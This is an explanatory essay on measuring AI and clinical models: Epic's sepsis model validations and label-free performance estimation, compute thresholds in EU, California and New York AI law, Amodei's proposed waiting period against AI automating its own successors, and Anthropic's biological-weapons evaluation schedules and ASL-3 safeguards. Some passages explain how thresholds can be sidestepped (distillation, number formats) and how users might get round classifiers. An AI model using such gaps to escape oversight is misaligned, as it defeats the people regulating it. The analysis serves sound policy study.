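Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The company's own tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUC was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and 12% of these involved sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). It identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in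 time.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from how the two analyses labeled sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had acted. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

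Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found a pooled AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in November 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. The first validation of the second version across several health systems, by Wong and colleagues, appeared in February 2026, more than three years after its release. It covered 227,091 hospital visits, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. The researchers set the alert threshold separately for each health system so that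 the sensitivity would be 60%:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the study | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Sensitivity if those cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The last row is calculated from the others. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the study left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If the hospital counts these patients as missed, the alert breaks the 50% rule at two of the four systems. Leaving them out makes sense if staff can already see that these patients are ill, but the rule has to specify whether to count them.

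A rule based on a model's accuracy also has to define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the model on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. When they counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid test, a sign that staff already suspected sepsis, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75.

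Staff at Mass General Brigham didn't see the scores, so the model could not have changed the outcomes. Hospitals can easily run such a silent test before they switch a model on, but not afterwards. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### What a hospital can see sooner

Hospitals can count a model's alerts immediately. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports alerts from Epic's first model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first cases to 21% three weeks after. Over the same period, the hospitals canceled elective surgery and their number of patients fell by 35%. Even if this drop had consisted entirely of patients without alerts, the share would have risen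 only to 14%, so the drop explains less than half of the increase.

But the alert rate can't show whether the extra alerts were wrong, since the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed attention. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many, without waiting to learn how accurate the alerts were. Such a pause can be reasonable even if the alerts are accurate, because staff have limited time to respond.

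Hospitals can also test whether recent patients differ from those the model learned from. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, did this for a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their software tested whether the model's outputs for the two groups differed by more than chance. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which mattered because the model's AUC fell by 0.12 among patients with respiratory disease. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020 when it used a 14-day rolling window. How well such tests work depends heavily on the number of patients, according to *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, so a shorter window gives an earlier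 but less reliable warning.

Hospitals can sometimes check a model sooner by using an earlier outcome. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well it predicts five-day survival. This shortens the wait by 25 days, but the hospital would not notice if the model got worse only for patients who die after day five.

### Estimating sensitivity from the model's own probabilities

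None of these signals gives a figure to compare with the 50% limit. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get one without diagnoses. The method requires a calibrated model, which means, for example, that if the model gives a group of patients a 20% probability of sepsis, 20% of them have it.

Take ten patients, and suppose the model raises an alert at a probability of 0.5 or more:

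| | Stated probabilities of sepsis | Expected sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Four patients with an alert | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Six patients without one | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0 |

The expected number of cases in each group is the sum of its patients' probabilities. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 1.0), or 75%. Ten patients are too few for a firm estimate, because there is a one-in-three chance that the model missed nobody. Kivimäki and colleagues' method also gives the range of likely values, which narrows as patients are added.

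Suppose an infection spreads whose early signs the model never learned to recognize. The model gives the next ten patients the same probabilities as before, but those without an alert are four times as likely to have sepsis as it calculates. The expected number of missed cases is 4, and the real sensitivity is 3 ÷ (3 + 4), or 43%. The estimate is still 75% because it uses only the model's probabilities, so the hospital would keep an alert that its rule required it to withdraw.

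The estimate is more useful when the mix of patients changes but the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. If more patients arrive with vague symptoms, the model gives more middling probabilities and the estimated accuracy falls. Kivimäki (2025) points out in *Confidence-based monitoring* that calibration usually gets worse even when only the mix changes, and he and his colleagues developed a method that adapts the calibration to the new mix. The method can't help with the unfamiliar infection, where the same symptoms now carry a different risk, because only new diagnoses would reveal that change.

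Dutta and colleagues noted that a score of 60 from Epic's model did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Before trying any of this, hospitals that use the model would therefore have to convert its scores into probabilities, using past patients with known diagnoses.

### How far off the estimates are

Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, tested several such methods on three large collections of chest X-rays. They trained models to detect three conditions, estimated each model's performance without the diagnoses, and compared the estimates with its actual performance. Estimates of accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on X-rays from the collection used for training and about 5 points on X-rays from the others.

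Accuracy is not very useful for judging sepsis models, because if 3% of patients have sepsis, a model that never raises an alert is 97% accurate. The method in the ten-patient example was considerably worse at estimating sensitivity than accuracy, and failed badly on positive predictive value. Flühmann and colleagues got better results by first using patients with known diagnoses to correct the model's overconfidence, separately for positive and negative predictions.

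They also varied the share of X-rays showing one of the conditions, originally 38%, between 5% and 95%. None of the methods estimated performance well. In another test, they trained a model to rely on white bars added to the images, then made the bars misleading. The estimates fell as the model got worse, but not far enough, so a rule that relied on them to decide when to withdraw an alert could leave a failing one in use.

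In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues combined several measures of confidence and calibrated each diagnosis separately, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced the error by 43% in real-world classification. In preliminary tests, Flühmann's team had found no conclusive benefit from calibrating each class separately. The results may differ because the best estimator depends heavily on the case, as Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (2025).

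If estimates of sensitivity were off by 5 points on average, the standard deviation of the errors would be about 6 points, assuming they are normally distributed. To be 95% confident that the real sensitivity is above 50%, the hospital would have to act when the estimate fell to about 60%. With the thresholds the researchers chose, the four health systems in the 2026 validation would have been at that setpoint from the start. This margin covers only random error, so it wouldn't protect against estimates that are consistently too high.

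The X-ray researchers already had the diagnoses and withheld them from the estimators, so their tests measure the estimates' error but not how long a hospital would take to discover it. In a working hospital, the estimate would be ready the same day, but staff might need a month or more of confirmed cases to discover that it was wrong. Hospitals could sensibly use the estimate to decide when doctors should review a sample of recent records, including those of patients without alerts. *TRIAGE* likewise recommends combining proxies with periodic checks on data from new patients.

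### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked manufacturers to plan for monitoring but has not settled how they should do it. Its draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, said manufacturers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to performance changes after a product is on the market. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found such plans for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the agency.

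On September 30, 2025, FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in use and to detect changes over time, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency reasoned that tests on old data don't effectively predict how a device will behave once patients, equipment and clinical practice change. It also asked what should trigger a reassessment. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the request set no new requirements.

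RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that industry groups and the device maker Olympus argued against new controls. They wanted FDA to rely on the quality systems that manufacturers must already have, which cover complaints, feedback and defective products. Those systems work well for faults that someone notices. But if the software fails to flag a patient with sepsis, a complaint is unlikely, because staff may never learn that it should have warned them.

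In 2026, the FDA relaxed its oversight of some tools whose recommendations clinicians can review themselves. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the agency's priorities for the year also included new frameworks for evaluating performance in use, which it had not yet published.

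## Training compute as a legal trigger for AI rules

Lawmakers would like to know whether an AI model will be dangerous before anyone trains it, but at that point there is nothing to test. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have therefore based their rules on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a proxy for dangerous capability. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and developers can forecast compute because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

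### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. So

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active ones. For a model with 300 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens,

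6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25

A developer can check its estimate of training compute against the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second and run at 40% of that speed, the training takes 78 days and uses about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. That total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26, which the same model would reach only if it were trained on about 56 trillion tokens.

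The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns to repeat what worked. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at each of 5 million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so this stage adds 7.7 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to about 3.5 × 10^25.

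### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. A developer can know before training starts that a planned run will exceed the threshold, so in its July 2025 guidelines the Commission asks developers to estimate the total before a large pretraining run. They can calculate it from the hardware or the size of the model, to within 30%. They must include the compute used for fine-tuning (later training that adapts the model) and for generating artificial training data.

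A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation as algorithms and hardware improve. The amendments it proposed in November 2025 mostly concerned other parts of the Act and did not change the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. According to the National Law Review, the law applies to anyone who has trained or started to train a model above that threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on companies with revenue above $500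 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must provide only a high-level report.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a threshold of 10^26 operations. That version also covered models below the threshold if they were trained on a larger model's outputs at a cost of more than $5 million. Amendments in 2026 brought the law close to California's and added the $500 million revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

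State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* records that the state's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider, including whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders have much more trouble verifying it.

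### Who sees the number

| Who | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Planned compute, then a running total | Before and during training |
| European Commission | The developer's notification | Within two weeks of the developer knowing that the model will pass 10^25 |
| California's regulators | A published report on the model, which need not give its compute | By the model's release |
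| Public | Estimates by outsiders, if any | Usually after release |

The public is learning less about how much compute AI developers use for training. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected public data on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. It found compute figures for all 35 downloadable models but for only eight of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models released in 2026. Outsiders therefore know the training compute mainly of models whose developers already share the most.

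### The same count buys more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put the gain at about sixfold a year. An earlier study led by Ho, from 2024, had found about threefold. If a capability takes 10^26 operations when a law passes, these rates imply that it will later take:

| Years after the law passes | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
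|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the sixfold rate, a result that took developers 10^26 operations then would take 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026.

Legislators could allow for this with the margin formula if they applied it to the exponent. A sixfold yearly gain lowers the exponent by 0.78 a year. If California reviews its threshold annually and the legislature takes another year to act, the lag is two years:

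26 − (0.78 × 2) ≈ 24.4

The threshold would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations to keep covering the capability that 10^26 operations could produce at the start. The count is accurate enough, since the 30% error that the Commission tolerates shifts the exponent by only about 0.1. But the relation between the count and capability changes, which is the same problem that arose with the bacteria counts in Ohio and Chicago.

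Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Reinforcement learning may have contributed, since the acceleration roughly coincided with a growing focus on it, but the timing doesn't prove this. The laws count an operation in reinforcement learning the same as one in pretraining, so if the former adds more capability, total training compute understates what the model can do.

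Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link further. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 operations. A model with 100 billion active parameters then trains on those tokens and 9 trillion others, which takes 6 × 10^24. The total is 8 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold, although the large model may have needed 3 × 10^26 to train. The Commission counts the operations used to write the training text, but this hardly helps. New York's original clause on distillation addressed the problem directly.

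A count of training compute also leaves out the compute spent when people use the model. A model with 300 billion active parameters that writes 10 million tokens while working on one problem performs 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of its training compute in the earlier example. It may solve harder problems if it can write a hundred times as much, but its legal status stays the same. Costa notes that tests with a fixed budget can understate what systems can do or rank them in the wrong order.

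### Anthropic's figures for 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). This gave regulators a reason to doubt the 10^26 threshold. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification on social media that the under-10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

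Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model. "Most" implies that some Claude models used more, so Anthropic still has the law's company-level duties. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't cover its smaller models, however capable they are. A company as efficient as Anthropic that never used more than 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model would have no duties under the law, while a less efficient company with a weaker model could be fully covered.

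The error can be large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. After Kaplan's post, he considered what would explain a quarter of that figure, 7.5 × 10^25. Only the higher figure would have put the models above California's threshold.

Part of Nesov's revision concerned number formats. Chips can work with 8-bit numbers or more precise 16-bit ones, and he notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips process 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, while older chips process them only twice as fast. Because California's law counts every operation equally, the same Rubin chips running for the same time could produce a count more than four times as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

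backslashN thought the news was very bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, since a dangerous model might not need one. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that one of Anthropic's stronger models, Claude Fable 5.0, had taken 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods were three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10^26.

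### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then use tests to decide what precautions those models need. For this purpose, compute can be a rough measure of danger, as long as the threshold covers nearly every dangerous model without burdening too many harmless ones. If a false alarm means only that a developer has to file a short report, and a miss could mean a catastrophe, the threshold should be low.

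People disagree about how low the threshold is. In October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, circulated in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover much smaller startups. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he added on November 30 that the threshold was about one hundredth of the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOPs. Kaplan's post came four days later. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models turned out to be at less than ten times the threshold, and possibly below it.

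Sacks was right that more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Whether that is a flaw depends on what lawmakers want the threshold to catch. If they want to catch models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and it will eventually cover so many developers that compute is useless as a filter. If they are worried about the newest and least understood models, the threshold has to keep up with the compute that leading companies use, which may mean raising it. Sacks took the second view when he asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier". California's revenue test makes a low threshold easier to accept by sparing small companies the heaviest duties, but a small company can also train a dangerous model.

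### Measuring capability instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and is often expressed as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

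Developers can read the loss during training and forecast it beforehand, so it is available almost as early as compute. It also improves when algorithms do. For that reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus called it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap if that stage has driven recent progress. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text, and would have to make sure nobody had trained on that text.

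A law could instead refer to scores on capability tests, as many developers' own safety policies do. Outside evaluators could run the tests, but only once a model exists, so the law would lose the early warning that a compute threshold gives. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that measures of AI capability, unlike a thermometer, don't have units of equal size. This matters a great deal for a rule about how much better one model is than another, but less for a simple threshold, which requires only that a higher score reliably mean a more capable model.

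Tests also change, which makes it hard to carry a legal threshold from one version to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Costa compared seven systems on two versions of this measure. On average, a model that scored 16 times as high as another on the old version scored about 28 times as high on the new one, so legislators couldn't convert an old threshold by multiplying by a constant. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 main measurements in Costa's data, so a legal trigger based on such evidence would depend heavily on one organization's methods. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

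### Rules for whole companies

If better algorithms drive progress, counting only the compute in a model's final training run leaves out the experiments that produced those algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rule based on a company's total research spending would cover an efficient developer even if each of its models stayed below 10^26 operations.

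Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, work out what such a rule would count. They want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable and leave the rest for safety research and products. They would rather count some harmless activities than miss ones that improve capabilities, because companies would have an incentive to relabel their work. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but then the company would gain nothing by shifting compute to safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also prefers limiting research compute to blocking individual models that reach capability thresholds.

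The company could total this compute every day from its own records. Regulators would need access to the same records, and someone would have to decide how to classify each project. Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its compute, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such figures.

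Revenue is much easier to check than training compute, but it is a poor guide to danger. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows quickly in January doesn't face the heavier duties until the following January. A well-funded laboratory with no products might never face them.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give another reason to look at whole companies, which is that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. They want auditors to examine how a company uses AI internally, protects its models and makes safety decisions. They define frontier systems as those whose performance is at most a year behind the best. That definition adjusts as the best systems improve, without anyone revising a number, but a developer can't be sure before training whether a model will meet it.

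### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for federal legislation that include a trigger based on capabilities rather than training compute. To prevent AI models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, a developer that trains a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the federal law would mostly be a minimum, so states could keep stricter rules.

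This trigger is the jump in capability from one model to the next. The developer would be the first to measure it, once the model existed, and outside evaluators could check the result. The clause specifies neither a test nor how large the jump must be, so a company could double a score through five successive improvements of 15% and argue that none of them was significant. If the wait applied to every new version, the company could not make that argument, and nobody would need to measure anything before the wait began. Testers could use the wait to find out what the model can do, whereas under most of the other rules the developer can carry on until somebody has a result.

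Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 and generously assumed that it covered every incremental improvement. The median delay was about two months for AI that fully automates AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates are very uncertain. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

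Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow longer over time. Lifland estimates that the 14-day version would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force throughout. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. By his reckoning, the waits would total only 12 weeks even if six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI.

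Anthropic's commitment starts when a model's training ends, so its wording allows researchers to use an unfinished version earlier. It also covers only research meant to make future models more capable, which raises the classification problem that Westover and Sheffield describe. A regulator couldn't enforce either condition from a compute count or a test score. Someone would have to see how the company's researchers were using the model, and Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.

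## Biological weapons thresholds: tests that finish after the next model arrives

One of the oldest capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies concerns biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for strong protections once a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Nobody can measure that help directly, and the studies that come closest take so long that stronger models are available before the results are in.

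### Why the help has to be inferred

The trigger variable compares two chances:

help = chance of success with the model ÷ chance of success without it

Researchers can't let anyone try to build a biological weapon, and people who want to build one don't volunteer for studies. Even if such an experiment were possible, successes would be too rare for a study of ordinary size to detect a model's effect. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded without a model and three in 10,000 succeeded with it, a study would need about 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

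The answer also depends on what people could use instead of the model. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) chose search engines and textbooks as the baseline and left out other companies' language models, so that developers couldn't use one dangerous model to justify the next. If the baseline moved with each new model, a large increase could build up unnoticed in small steps, as it could under Amodei's proposed waiting period.

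### Four proxies, from fastest to closest

Evaluators use four main kinds of evidence instead:

| Proxy | Typical time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, in which the model answers questions | Hours | Whether a novice could use the answers |
| Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model | Days to weeks | Mistakes that a specialist would catch and a novice wouldn't |
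| Controlled studies of planning, in which people write plans with or without the model | Weeks | Skill with laboratory equipment |
| Laboratory trials, in which people do related but permitted work with or without the model | Months | Obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory |

To assess Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red-teaming and two trials of how much the model helped people.

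Knowledge tests are much better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that scores poorly can't help much, as long as the score reflects missing knowledge and not refusals to answer. To rule out refusals, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing models without their safety training. But a model that scores well may still be of little use to a novice, who may not know what to ask or may miss wrong answers. Once every new model scores well, the tests no longer help the company decide anything.

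### A sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic allowed for slow tests by designing them to trigger below the dangerous level of capability. It aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in "effective compute". It promised to test after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months.

Effective compute is roughly the compute a model would have taken to train without any improvements in training methods. If a developer uses 10^25 operations to build a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 with the old methods, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25. The measure therefore rises as training methods improve, unlike the operation counts in EU and Californian law. Anthropic planned to estimate it from the model's abilities, such as how well it predicts text it hasn't seen.

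In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm at one test. By the next test its effective compute is four times as high, which leaves it below the dangerous level by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If effective compute grows by a factor of g a year, the time it takes to grow n-fold is

months = 12 × ln n ÷ ln g

In defining a separate threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic's current policy gives an example of ninefold growth a year, half from more compute and half from better methods (3 × 3). With the sixfold yearly gain in methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, growth would be 18-fold:

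| | Ninefold growth a year | 18-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold increase, when the next test is due | 7.6 months | 5.8 months |
| Sixfold increase, when the buffer runs out | 9.8 months | 7.4 months |
| Time left to act | 2.2 months | 1.7 months |

That time had to cover the tests, because training continued while they ran, but not building new safeguards, because Anthropic had promised to pause training if those weren't ready. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. A later version of the policy expected testing and the decision to take about a month. At 18-fold growth, a month uses up a factor of 1.27, leaving only about 1.2 of the original 1.5 for errors in the tests.

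The three-month rule gave better protection. Anthropic added it to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, but at 18-fold growth it would also have required a test each time effective compute doubled, when more than four months of the buffer remained.

A bigger weakness was that nobody knew how a model's effective compute related to the help it could give a novice. Anthropic had no equivalent of the calculations that connect a reactor's instrument readings to the state of its fuel. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page of policy updates that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

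### From a number to an argument

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. The most recent tests had finished three days late, which Anthropic said had let its teams get better results. Some tests had also omitted basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it make several attempts and keeping the best.

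| Policy | When Anthropic had to assess a model | What it had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | That the model had not triggered tests set about sixfold below the danger level |
| October 2024 | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of other improvements | That the model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold |
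| February 2026 | In a report every three to six months, and on releasing a significantly more capable model | How much risk remained after safeguards, and why the benefits justified it |

The longer interval removed most of the protection that the testing schedule had provided. At 18-fold annual growth, a fourfold rise takes 5.8 months, so the wait between tests nearly doubled. Anthropic had reason to prefer one careful test to two rushed ones. But a longer wait calls for a larger margin, and the new policy didn't specify one.

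Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough from the threshold. Staff had to identify the likely ways someone could misuse the model, show by testing that it lacked the necessary skills, and forecast how it might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes these forecasts as informal. The policy also allowed a company officer to limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold. This is sensible because the next test then comes sooner when there is less room for error.

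### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

If Anthropic couldn't make the case, the 2025 policy required it to act as though the model had passed the threshold. In a footnote, the company anticipated a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but still couldn't rule out the risk.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. They include classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger security against theft of the model. Eight days before the release, the company had changed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because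 someone found a way around the safeguards than because someone stole the model.

A biological weapon could do so much harm that even a small chance of one justifies safeguards. The 2025 rule put the burden of proof in the right place, because poor tests led to more protection. Under an ordinary rule, a company with poor tests could carry on because it had found no danger.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the result as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. This uncertainty also made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

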